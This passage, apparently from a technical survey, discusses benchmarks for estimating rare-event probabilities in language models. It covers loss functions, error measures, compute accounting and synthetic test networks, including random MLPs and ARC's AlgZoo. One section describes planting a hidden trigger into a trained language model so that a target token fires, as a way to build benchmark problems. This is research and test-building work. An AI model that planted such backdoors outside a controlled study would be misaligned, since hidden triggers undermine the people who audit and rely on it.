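Three ways of scoring on the one-layer model produce three different winners. The last two rows use a corrected version of QLD's code.

| Loss | ITGIS | MHIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itakura–Saito, after the fitted correction | 1.37 | 1.55 | 1.70 | |
| Shifted-Power Bregman, α = 1.5 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| Shifted-Power Bregman, α = 2 | 84,000 | 312,000 | 7.9 | 670 |

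The last two rows show losses for the same estimates. Raising α from 1.5 to 2 puts QLD ahead of GA-AMLS on all three models, because QLD tends to overestimate and α = 2 penalizes underestimates heavily. An estimate a million times too low has a loss of nearly a million when ε is small enough, so a few severe underestimates can determine the average. On the two-layer model, GA-AMLS has an average loss of 20,500, and the hexadecimal inputs account for 93% of it.

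The right penalty depends on what the estimate is for. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release may prefer an overestimate to an underestimate, but someone with limited time for audits will waste some of it on the false alarms that overestimates cause. Parulekar and Liu suggest α = 1.5 for comparing methods in general and values from 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk.

An optional rarity premium γ multiplies each target's loss by p^(−γ). With γ = 1, a target that is ten times rarer counts ten times as much. At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS still outperformed QLD with γ = 1 and γ = 2, even without the noisiest targets. However, the premium gives the most weight to the targets with the least certain reference values.

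With three parameters to set, an author could easily pick the combination that favours a new method. Authors can prevent this by fixing the penalty before running the test and reporting the balanced version alongside any other.

### Errors over repeated runs

Engineers commonly run a method many times on the same problem and report how much the estimates vary. This variation leaves out any bias, which can be nearly all of the error. In Parulekar and Liu's repeated runs of GA-AMLS and QLD, differences between runs on the same target accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance of the logarithmic error. Repeated runs are still worthwhile for language models, but the benchmark also has to compare the estimates with a reference value and cover many targets.

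Another common measure, the squared relative error averaged over runs, can rank an estimator that always returns zero above plain sampling. The squared relative error of an underestimate is at most 1, so an estimator that always returns zero scores exactly 1. Plain sampling with 65,536 draws scores about 15,000 at p = 10⁻⁹, because its rare hits produce huge overestimates.

Yang and colleagues found the same effect in their experiments. For one token with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰, the estimates were the worst they plotted, yet the improvement over plain sampling appeared to be the largest. They also point out that the average may depend on overestimates so rare that none occurs in the available runs, which makes the method look far more accurate than it is. Mean squared relative error is therefore unsuitable for these problems.

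Their replacement is the quantile log error. For each run they compute

|log₁₀(p̂/p)|,

the number of powers of ten between the estimate and the truth, and then take the 95th percentile over all runs. A value of 1 means that at least 95% of the estimates are within a factor of ten. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error, so a method that returns zero in more than 5% of runs has an infinite score. This is why plain sampling needs about three expected hits to reach a value of 1: with three expected hits, the chance of getting none is e⁻³, or 5%.

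To measure the quantile log error, Yang and colleagues drew 64,000 answers from each trained proposal and divided them into estimates. At 128 answers per estimate, this gave 500 estimates per event. On GPT-2, the average quantile log error was 1.17 for 60 single-token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, so 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of about 15 of the reference value.

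The measure ignores the worst 5% of runs, so a method that overestimates a millionfold in 4% of runs can have the same score as one that never does. All 500 estimates also come from a single trained proposal, so they don't show how much the result would change if the training were repeated. The measure isn't specific to language models, and engineers could use it unchanged on their own test functions.

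### What a count of model calls leaves out

Engineers measure effort by the number of calls to the limit-state function. One call may be a finite element analysis that takes hours, so the rest of the computation adds little to the total time. The function is also usually a black box that returns a single number, so every method gets the same information from a call.

Neither condition holds for Wu and Hilton's budget of about 65,536 model calls per target. ITGIS needs a backward pass as well as a forward pass for each input. MHIS makes 98,304 calls because it discards the first third of its random walk. QLD runs 65,536 forward passes once and reuses the activations for all 256 targets, which works out to 256 calls per target. GA-AMLS reuses activations in the same way, so it ties with QLD for the fewest calls per target. But it then spends hundreds of times as long as QLD on each target,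 and it uses the most computing time of the four methods.

Parulekar and Liu leave the shared forward passes out of their time per target. That is reasonable for a large batch of targets, but someone interested in a single event would still have to run all 65,536 passes.

Plain sampling can share its draws too, because each sample counts toward the estimate for every token. ITGIS makes 16.8 million calls for 256 targets. In the same number of plain samples, a target with probability 10⁻⁵ would appear about 168 times, enough to estimate its probability to within 8%. About a quarter of the benchmark's targets would appear roughly eight or more times, giving a relative error of 36% or less. The budget of 65,536 calls is the right comparison for estimating the probability of one target, but it understates what plain sampling can do when estimating all 256.

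Methods that train a proposal have another cost. Yang and colleagues include it in a compute-weighted gain,

(N_MC · c_MC) / (N · c + c_train),

where N_MC and N are the numbers of draws that plain sampling and the new method need for the same accuracy, c_MC and c are the computing times per draw, and c_train is the time spent on training. One of their events is that "the", "was" and "and" appear in that order in a 10-token answer, which has a probability of 0.0026. Iterative Unalignment, which trains a modified copy of the model as its proposal, needs 96 draws for this event, compared with 1,156 for plain sampling. That is 12 times fewer draws, but with training included it takes 59 times as long. For 80 combinations of a single token, a model and an answer length, with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the median gain including training was 5,670.

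These figures exclude the work of choosing settings. Wu and Hilton tried nine values of the temperature, which controls how far an input search departs from the original distribution. They tested each value on 100 tokens for every combination of search, model and input distribution. Choosing one setting therefore took 900 estimates per combination, compared with at most 256 in the test itself.

A count of calls is therefore still useful, but benchmarks for language models should also report the number of backward passes, the total computing time, and how much of the work can be shared across targets.

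### Hidden problems and held-out distributions

Authors can fit a method to the problems used to judge it, even without meaning to. The 2019 Black-box Reliability Challenge made this harder by hiding the formulas for its limit-state functions. Contestants could only submit inputs and receive values of g, and the organisers limited the number of calls. The contest's documentation now gives the formulas and the reference values, so the 27 problems no longer offer this protection.

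The same rules would exclude every language model estimator in Wu and Hilton's benchmark except plain sampling, because the others need gradients, activations or logits, and a service that returned only the top token would provide none of these. A hidden test could still work if contestants submitted finished code and the organisers ran it on secret models and targets, limiting computing time instead of the number of calls.

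As a simpler safeguard, Wu and Hilton held back four of their eight input distributions until the methods were final. The table gives the Itakura–Saito losses for each group of four, averaged over the three models.

| | Four development distributions | Four held-out distributions |
|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 1.82 | 1.50 |
| MHIS | 1.59 | 1.53 |
| QLD | 2.06 | 1.91 |
| Best constant guess | 2.63 | 2.51 |

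Judging by the constant guess, the held-out distributions are slightly easier. Even allowing for this, none of the methods did noticeably worse on them, so there is no sign of overfitting to the first four. But MHIS is clearly better than ITGIS on the first four and slightly worse on the held-out ones, which suggests that four distributions are too few to rank methods with similar performance.

The split protects against only some kinds of overfitting. Both halves use the same three models, and Wu and Hilton tuned the temperatures on all eight distributions. They tuned on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which plain sampling can estimate with a modest compute budget, so they needed no reference values for rarer tokens. Anyone who wants to estimate a rare event in a new model can use this method unchanged, although the best settings for common events may not be the best for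 rare ones.

Parulekar and Liu kept the same split and tuned GA-AMLS on the same range of probabilities. By then, Wu and Hilton had published results for other methods on the last four distributions. Those four distributions will protect less against overfitting as more researchers reuse them.

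## Synthetic networks whose rare-event probability is known

Wu and Hilton obtained their reference values by counting hits in a large sample, so the values are least precise for the rarest targets. A better substitute for the engineers' test functions would be a network whose rare-event probability someone can calculate. Ideally it would have five properties:

- The probability has an exact value, or at least proved bounds.
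- The author can make the event as rare as needed.
- The inputs or outputs are strings of tokens.
- The author can make the event harder to find without changing its probability.
- New instances take little work to produce, so that nobody can tune a method to the published ones.

Six families of networks have some of these properties. Two are already public problem sets, but neither includes scoring for rare events. The other four are constructions that someone would still have to turn into a benchmark.

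### Listing every input

A model with a vocabulary of 16 tokens and inputs of 8 tokens has 16⁸ = 2³² possible inputs. Wu and Hilton ran each of their models on that same number of random strings for each input distribution. The same number of calls would be enough to run the small model once on every input, and adding up the probabilities of the inputs that produce the target would give the exact probability of the target. Estimating a target probability of 10⁻⁹ from 2³² random samples instead has a relative error of 48%.

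Listing also doesn't require running every string separately. In a standard language model, the internal vectors at each position depend only on the tokens up to that position, so strings with the same opening can share the work for that opening. This reduces the number of token positions processed from 34 billion to 4.6 billion.

The top predictions for all 2³² inputs fit in about 2 gigabytes. Anyone with that file can calculate the probability of each output by adding the probabilities of the inputs that produce it, and can repeat the calculation for a different input distribution. If all inputs are equally likely, the smallest nonzero probability an output can have is 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. These probabilities are exact only for a fixed numerical precision, because rounding can change which of two nearly tied logits is higher.

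However, the small vocabulary makes searching too easy. A string of 8 tokens has only 120 neighbours that differ from it in one token, compared with about 1.6 million for a 33-token string in Wu and Hilton's vocabulary. A search can try all 120, so this family can't test whether gradients help. With the full vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, 2³² calls would be enough to cover every string of two tokens, but not of three.

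A verifier, a program that proves statements about a network, can sometimes cover more inputs than anyone could list. It fixes the first few tokens and calculates bounds on the logits that hold for every possible continuation. If the bounds show that the target can't have the highest logit, the verifier rules out the whole group of inputs. If they show that the target must have the highest logit, the verifier adds the group's probability to a lower bound on the target's probability. The gap between the lower and upper bounds is the total probability of the undecided groups. To estimate a probability of 10⁻⁹ to within 10%, that total must be below about 10⁻¹⁰. Bounds usually get looser with every layer, so this is realistic only for small networks.

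For some functions, we can also count the inputs that produce the rare event exactly without listing every input. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) mentions random logical formulas as a problem for estimators. Suppose a formula has 155 clauses, each requiring at least one of three true-or-false conditions to hold. A random assignment of the variables violates a given clause with probability 1/8, so the probability of satisfying all 155, averaged over random formulas, is (7/8)¹⁵⁵, or 1.0 × 10⁻⁹. Individual formulas differ widely from this average, but programs called model counters can find the exact number of satisfying assignments for a formula with 60 variables. The formula can then be written as a neural network with one hidden unit per clause. Using fewer variables with the same number of clauses makes satisfying assignments harder to find.

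### Planted triggers

A trigger's probability can be calculated exactly even with a large vocabulary and longer inputs. Suppose an input has 30 tokens, each drawn independently from 1,000 equally likely ones, and the event happens if the tokens A, B and C appear next to each other in that order. The pattern can start at 28 positions and appears at each with probability 10⁻⁹, so the event's probability is about 2.8 × 10⁻⁸.

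This sum counts strings with two copies of the pattern twice. A finite automaton, a machine that reads one token at a time and remembers only which of a few states it is in, gives the exact count. Here the state is the number of pattern tokens matched so far:

| Current state | Next token is A | Next token is B | Next token is C | Any other token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
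| 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The automaton starts in state 0 with probability 1. Each token moves the probability in every state along the transitions in the table. The probability in state 3 after 30 tokens is the rare-event probability, which is lower than 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ by only about one part in 10⁸.

For this pattern the simple sum would have been enough, but the automaton also handles cases where it isn't. If other tokens may come between A, B and C, a wrong token no longer resets the count, and the probability rises to 4.0 × 10⁻⁶. If each token depends on the one before it, the automaton's state must also include the last token, which requires at most 4,000 states. The family therefore doesn't need the independent tokens that Wu and Hilton used.

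Adding a fourth token to the pattern lowers the probability to 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹. For finer control, the author can accept any of ten tokens in the last position, which makes the event ten times as likely.

A separate parameter λ, between 0 and 1, can control how hard the search is. Let m be the length of the longest run of pattern tokens, starting from A, that appears anywhere in the string. The network's score is 3 for a complete match and λm otherwise. At λ = 0, the score is flat until the whole trigger is present, so search methods can only guess. At λ = 1, each additional correct token raises the score by the same amount.

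Splitting can then use the number of matched tokens as its levels. But splitting uses only the order of the scores, so it does just as well at λ = 0.01. Letting the other tokens add random amounts to the score would make λ matter, because a partial match would then be visible only if λ is large compared with this noise.

A benchmark author can put the trigger into a trained language model by adding 28 hidden units, one for each position where the trigger can start, and lowering the target token's logit so far that only these units can make that token the top prediction. The rare-event probability is still known exactly, and the rest of the model processes text as before, but the 28 units are easy to spot in the weights.

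Training the model to respond to the trigger would hide the trigger better, but then the rare-event probability would no longer be known for certain. If the model never produces the target on a million strings without the trigger, the rate of false alarms could still be as high as 3 × 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence, about 100 times the probability of the trigger.

### Permutations

In Wu and Hilton's SHA-256 example, no search can find the rare output, but the estimate of its probability depends on treating the hash as random. A permutation of 60-bit strings avoids this assumption because each output comes from exactly one input. If all inputs are equally likely, so are all outputs, and the probability that an output begins with 30 zeros is exactly 2⁻³⁰, or about 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. With a vocabulary of 16, each token can represent four bits, so the input is 15 tokens long.

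Cryptographers often build permutations from repeated rounds, in a design called a Feistel network. Each round splits the string into a left half L and a right half R, and replaces

(L, R) with (R, L ⊕ F(R)),

where F is any function that scrambles 30 bits, and ⊕ flips the bits of L wherever F(R) has a 1. The new string still contains R, so anyone can calculate F(R) and undo the round. The result is therefore a permutation whatever F is, and the left half ends up all zeros with probability exactly 2⁻³⁰ after any number of rounds.

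The number of rounds controls how hard it is to find such an input:

| Rounds | Left half of the output | How a search can make it zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | L | Change the bits of L one at a time |
| 1 | R | Change the bits of R one at a time |
| 2 | L ⊕ F₁(R) | Keep R fixed and change the bits of L one at a time |
| 3 | R ⊕ F₂(L ⊕ F₁(R)) | Guess, if the functions look random |

With three rounds, changing any input bit scrambles the whole left half, so near misses no longer help the search. A black-box search needs about a billion guesses on average. The probability is the same in all four rows, so any difference in a method's accuracy between rows must come from how hard the search is.

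A method that identifies the rounds in the weights can still run them backwards. Preventing this requires a one-way permutation, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, even for someone who knows exactly how it works. Nobody has proved that one-way permutations exist, but there are good candidates.

However, a function can be hard to reverse in general and still make failing inputs easy to find. In its simplest form, the RSA encryption function cubes a number and keeps the remainder after division by a very large one. Cryptographers believe that this is hard to reverse for a typical output. But if the large number has 2,048 bits, any input below 2⁶⁷² has a cube below 2²⁰¹⁶, so its output begins with at least 32 zero bits. Anyone who notices this can produce failing inputs at will.

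An estimator that assumes uniform outputs would get every problem of this kind right without analysing the network. The author can make the answers vary by combining the permutation's 60 output bits in pairs, using "and" for some pairs, "exclusive or" for others and "or" for the rest. An estimator then has to identify the operations to get the right answer. For random bits, "and" gives zero with probability 3/4, "exclusive or" with probability 1/2, and "or" with probability 1/4. With ten pairs of each kind, all 30 results are zero with probability 5.2 × 10⁻¹¹.

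### Networks compiled from a known process

Compiling a network means calculating its weights from a program instead of training them. The automaton for the trigger is easy to compile. A hidden unit that adds two inputs, subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with 0 can detect a particular combination of state and token. The next layer turns these combinations into the new state.

The same approach works for output-side events. Suppose a model writes only two tokens, "up" with probability 0.1 and "down" with probability 0.9. A counter starts at 1, and the model stops when the counter reaches 0 or 10. This is a Markov chain, a random process in which the next step depends only on the current state. From a counter value of i, the probability of reaching 10 before 0 is

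(9ⁱ − 1)/(9¹⁰ − 1),

which is 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ from the starting value of 1.

The formula also gives the ideal score for every unfinished answer, which is infeasible to compute for a real language model. A benchmark could therefore check a method's intermediate results as well as its final estimate. For example, it could compare a trained importance sampling proposal with the perfect one, which writes "up" with probability 1 when the counter is at 1 and with probability 0.91 when the counter is at 2.

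This example is easy for splitting because the counter is an excellent score. The author can hide the counter by making the tokens swap meanings whenever the first one appears. The number of "up" tokens then no longer determines the counter, but the process is still a Markov chain, now with twice as many states, and the probability is unchanged.

Setting the weights by hand matters because a network trained on text from this process would only approximate it. If the network learned a probability of 0.11 for "up" instead of 0.10, the rare-event probability would be 5.9 × 10⁻⁹, or 2.6 times the intended value. The error at each step is small, but the event requires at least nine upward steps, so the errors multiply. Using the original process as the reference would then penalise an estimator that correctly estimated the trained network's probability.

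### The aim of outperforming sampling

The remaining two families come from the Alignment Research Center. After the work on language models, Hilton's team turned to simpler networks with random weights. The team aims to estimate a network's average output from its weights more accurately than sampling can with the same amount of computing.

The Alignment Research Center calls its guiding conjecture the matching sampling principle. If a network's output has variance V, the average of N random runs has an expected squared error of V/N. The conjecture is that every network has a short explanation that lets an algorithm do at least as well in about the same time by reasoning deductively from the network's structure instead of sampling. The Center calls such algorithms mechanistic but has no formal definition of the term.

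In a first version of the principle, the explanation could simply state the answer. The Center closed this loophole by adding a second, randomly chosen input and requiring the estimates to be as accurate as sampling on average over that input. A benchmark likewise needs fresh instances, so that a method cannot succeed by storing the answers.

The Center illustrates the potential gain with a harmful output that requires three independent conditions, each with probability one in a million. The probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, and the Center says that about three million samples would be enough to estimate it. The estimate would be rough, because each condition would occur only about three times, and the product of the three estimated probabilities would have a relative error of about 120%. Plain sampling would still need about 10¹⁸ samples to be as accurate.

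For rare events, however, an algorithm that always returns zero already has a lower squared error than plain sampling, so an estimator has to do much better than match sampling's error.

### Wide random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, study the simplest kind of deep network. (This is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu who worked with Hilton on language models.) A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, alternates between multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying a simple function to each coordinate. With L hidden layers it computes

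M(x) = W⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ φ(W⁽ᴸ⁾ … φ(W⁽¹⁾ x)),

where φ is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Each layer has n units, and the weights are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The inputs are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1.

The method, cumulant propagation, describes the distribution of each layer's activations without running any inputs through the network. A simple version tracks only the means and covariances:

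1. Start with the input's mean, which is zero, and its covariance matrix, which is the identity.
2. At a weight matrix W, replace the mean μ with Wμ and the covariance Σ with WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. At a ReLU, treat each coordinate as Gaussian and calculate its new mean and variance. A coordinate with mean 0 and variance 1, for example, ends up with mean 0.40 and variance 0.34.
4. Multiply the covariance between two coordinates by the average slope of the ReLU at each. The average slope is 1/2 for a coordinate with mean 0.
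5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each layer. The mean at the output is the estimate.

Steps 3 and 4 are approximations because the activations are not exactly Gaussian after the first ReLU. Cumulants measure this departure from a Gaussian distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and all higher ones are zero for a Gaussian. The third-order cumulants describe skew, including skew that appears only when three coordinates vary together. The full method tracks cumulants up to some order K and updates them at each ReLU using Hermite polynomials, which are suited to Gaussian variables.

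This works well in wide networks because each unit sums many small contributions, so its distribution is close to Gaussian and the higher cumulants are small. Wu and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of layers the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. They also prove that, for small enough errors, their fastest version is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to n. The proofs assume that φ is a polynomial, but the experiments use ReLU.

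At width 256, the best versions of the method had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling with the same amount of computation for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller for networks with four. With eight hidden layers, sampling did better than the method with K = 4. Computation here means the number of arithmetic operations. The method's advantage is smaller in running time, which Wu and colleagues attribute mostly to inefficient code.

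For rare events, they replaced the last ReLU with a function that is 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a probability. They tested 205 random networks of width 256, using K = 3 and about as much computing as 5,695 samples would take. They grouped the networks by true probability and divided the root mean squared error in each group by the root mean squared probability. A method that always guesses zero scores 100% on this measure.

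Plain sampling does worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1/5,695. Cumulant propagation kept the error below 30% at probabilities 100 times lower, about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. It was more accurate than the other methods until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/5,695, about 1.8 × 10⁻⁸. For still rarer events, no method did much better than guessing zero.

One alternative to cumulant propagation estimated the mean and variance of the last unit from samples and assumed a Gaussian tail, much like Wu and Hilton's Gaussian baseline. Another also estimated the third cumulant from samples. It did better than the first, but cumulant propagation did better than both.

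A small calculation suggests why skew matters so much and why the method eventually fails. A Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1 exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135. If the third cumulant is 0.3 instead of 0, the first correction raises the estimate to about 0.0031. At a threshold of 6, the same correction is about 11 times as large as the Gaussian probability, and the next term in the series is larger still, so a series with only a few terms is no longer reliable.

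These networks are more like structural reliability test problems than language modelling ones. Their inputs are already in standard normal space, and the unit's distance below the threshold is a numerical score. With no hidden layers, the failure boundary is flat and FORM is exact, but adding hidden layers bends the boundary. An engineer could run subset simulation on a 256-variable network without changing the method, even though the network has more variables than the largest problem in the 2019 Black-box Reliability Challenge, which had 225.

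The reference probabilities, however, come from sampling. Wu and colleagues used 2³⁴ samples, which leaves a relative error of about 6% at a probability of 1.8 × 10⁻⁸.

The Center has also worked on the simpler problem of estimating the probability that a random Gaussian vector has a nonnegative dot product with each of k random directions. Averaged over the choice of directions, this probability is exactly 2⁻ᵏ, though it varies between sets. It is also exactly 2⁻ᵏ for any set of mutually orthogonal directions. The region is an intersection of half-spaces, like the acceptance region for a target token, so the problem could test methods such as QLD on activations that are exactly Gaussian.

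The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* introduces a public contest on random networks. Contestants submit code that estimates a network's average activations from its weights, though they may also use sampling. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with the Center, counts arithmetic operations instead of measuring running time and ranks the final submissions on networks that no contestant has seen.

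The networks in the first full phase had 32 layers of 256 units. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the reference values took about 15,000 times as much computing as a contestant could use, so their random error is about 120 times smaller than a contestant would get from plain sampling. The second phase uses networks with 16 layers of 1,024 units. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) gives its closing date as 17 October 2026.

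The contest scores only average activations. To turn it into a benchmark for rare events, the organisers would have to add thresholds, as Wu and colleagues did, and compute much more precise reference values for the rarest events.

### AlgZoo

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of very small networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained to perform a simple task. The Center has spent the most time on networks that read a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second-largest. The numbers are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, so these networks do not take tokens either.

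A network in this group reads one number xₜ at a time and updates a vector h of hidden values:

h ← ReLU(W_hh h + W_hi xₜ).

After the last number, a third matrix turns h into one logit for each position. The Center tries to explain each network's accuracy by estimating it from the weights.

| Hidden units | Numbers in the sequence | Parameters | Accuracy | Estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
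| 2 | 2 | 10 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Much more efficient than sampling |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | About as efficient as sampling |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Not yet competitive with sampling |

The Center believes it more or less fully understands the first two. In the third, it found hidden units that track the largest number so far, or the largest number with one position left out. Using this idea, it built a network by hand that has 22 hidden units and is 99% accurate. But it could not explain most of the trained network's units in this way. It would consider an estimate that matched sampling a major breakthrough. Matching sampling is hard partly because the errors are so common that about 2,000 samples are enough to estimate an error rate of 4.7% to within 10% of its value.

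The smallest network has a much rarer error, whose probability follows from geometry. Given two numbers, the network should choose the smaller one, so the correct boundary is the line x₀ = x₁. Near that line, the trained network compares a₀x₀ with a₁x₁, and the two coefficients differ by about one part in 2¹¹, so its boundary is tilted by about 1/2¹² of a radian. The errors lie in two thin wedges between the lines, one on each side of the origin. Because the Gaussian inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, the probability of an error is the wedges' share of a full circle, 1/(2π · 2¹¹), or about 1 in 13,000.

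The Center also found values for the same ten parameters with which the network never makes a mistake. This shows how a trained network can differ from the process it has learned. Anyone who assumed that the trained network performed its task exactly would wrongly estimate its error rate as zero.

The hand-built version can become a rare-event problem with an exact answer. Multiplying its four recurrent weights, those in W_hh, by 1 + δ tilts the boundary, and the error probability becomes

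(arctan(1 + δ) − π/4)/π, or about δ/(2π) when δ is small.

With δ = 6.3 × 10⁻⁹, the probability is 10⁻⁹. The network must then run in double precision, because single precision would round δ away. FORM instead estimates the probability as one half, because the wedges reach the origin and the distance to the nearest failure is therefore zero.

### How the families compare

| Family | Reference probability | Rarity | Tokens | Difficulty of search | Status |
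|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small trained network with every input listed | Exact | Limited by the number of inputs | Yes, with a small vocabulary | Depends on training | Construction |
| Planted trigger | Exact if built by hand | Adjustable | Yes | Adjustable | Construction |
| Permutation | Exact | Adjustable | Yes, as groups of bits | Adjustable | Construction |
| Compiled chain or automaton | Exact | Adjustable | Yes | Adjustable | Construction |
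| Wide random network | From sampling | Adjustable with a threshold | No | Not directly adjustable | Public contest on average activations |
| AlgZoo's second-largest task | Calculable for the smallest network | Fixed by training | No | Not adjustable | Public networks with an accuracy challenge |

A benchmark author can make new instances in every family. For triggers, permutations and compiled networks, this only requires choosing new patterns or functions, which takes almost no computing. Each new small trained network requires training and another 2³² model calls, and each new random network requires a new reference sample.

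### Whether success would carry over

A network whose rare-event probability can be calculated must have some structure that makes the calculation possible. A trained language model may not have that structure, so a method can do well on the test problems and still fail on the model. For instance, a program that looked for hidden units responding to exactly three tokens would solve every hand-built trigger, but it might find nothing in a trained model where the same check is spread over hundreds of units.

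Random networks, by contrast, lack the structure that training creates. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method has good guarantees only for random weights. When they used its estimates to train a small network to imitate another one, the training was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest that the method may become less accurate as training changes the weights. The Alignment Research Center does not expect cumulant propagation to work for networks with a trained output layer, because the largest cumulants may be of high order, which the method omits.

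The Alignment Research Center hopes to solve random networks first and then work out how to adapt the methods to each step of training. It also argues that an algorithm that matches sampling on every network should do much better than sampling on trained ones, because trained networks have more structure to exploit. But no existing method comes close to matching sampling on every network, and the Center says its own methods break down as random networks get deeper. Its argument is a reason to continue the research, but it doesn't show that methods that succeed on random networks already work on trained ones.

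A stronger defence of synthetic problems is that they can expose failures. Wu and colleagues, for example, tested a version of cumulant propagation without two features that were essential according to their theory, including the exact calculation of each unit's variance. As the theory predicted, making the network wider no longer reduced the error, and the method did worse than sampling. They could see this clearly because they had accurate reference values, but they might have missed it in a language model with an uncertain reference.

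How much a failure matters depends on the test. No search can be expected to solve the three-round permutation efficiently, so failing there doesn't count against a search method. Missing a trigger when every correct token raises the score is much harder to excuse, as is being wrong by a factor of 500 million on a network with ten parameters.

Small trained networks with every input listed are the least vulnerable to the objection, because nobody designs their internal structure to make the answer calculable, but their inputs are far shorter than real prompts. To test how much this matters, researchers could run the same estimators on these networks and on Wu and Hilton's targets with probabilities near 10⁻⁵, where the sampled references have an error of only 0.5%, and check whether the same methods perform best on both.
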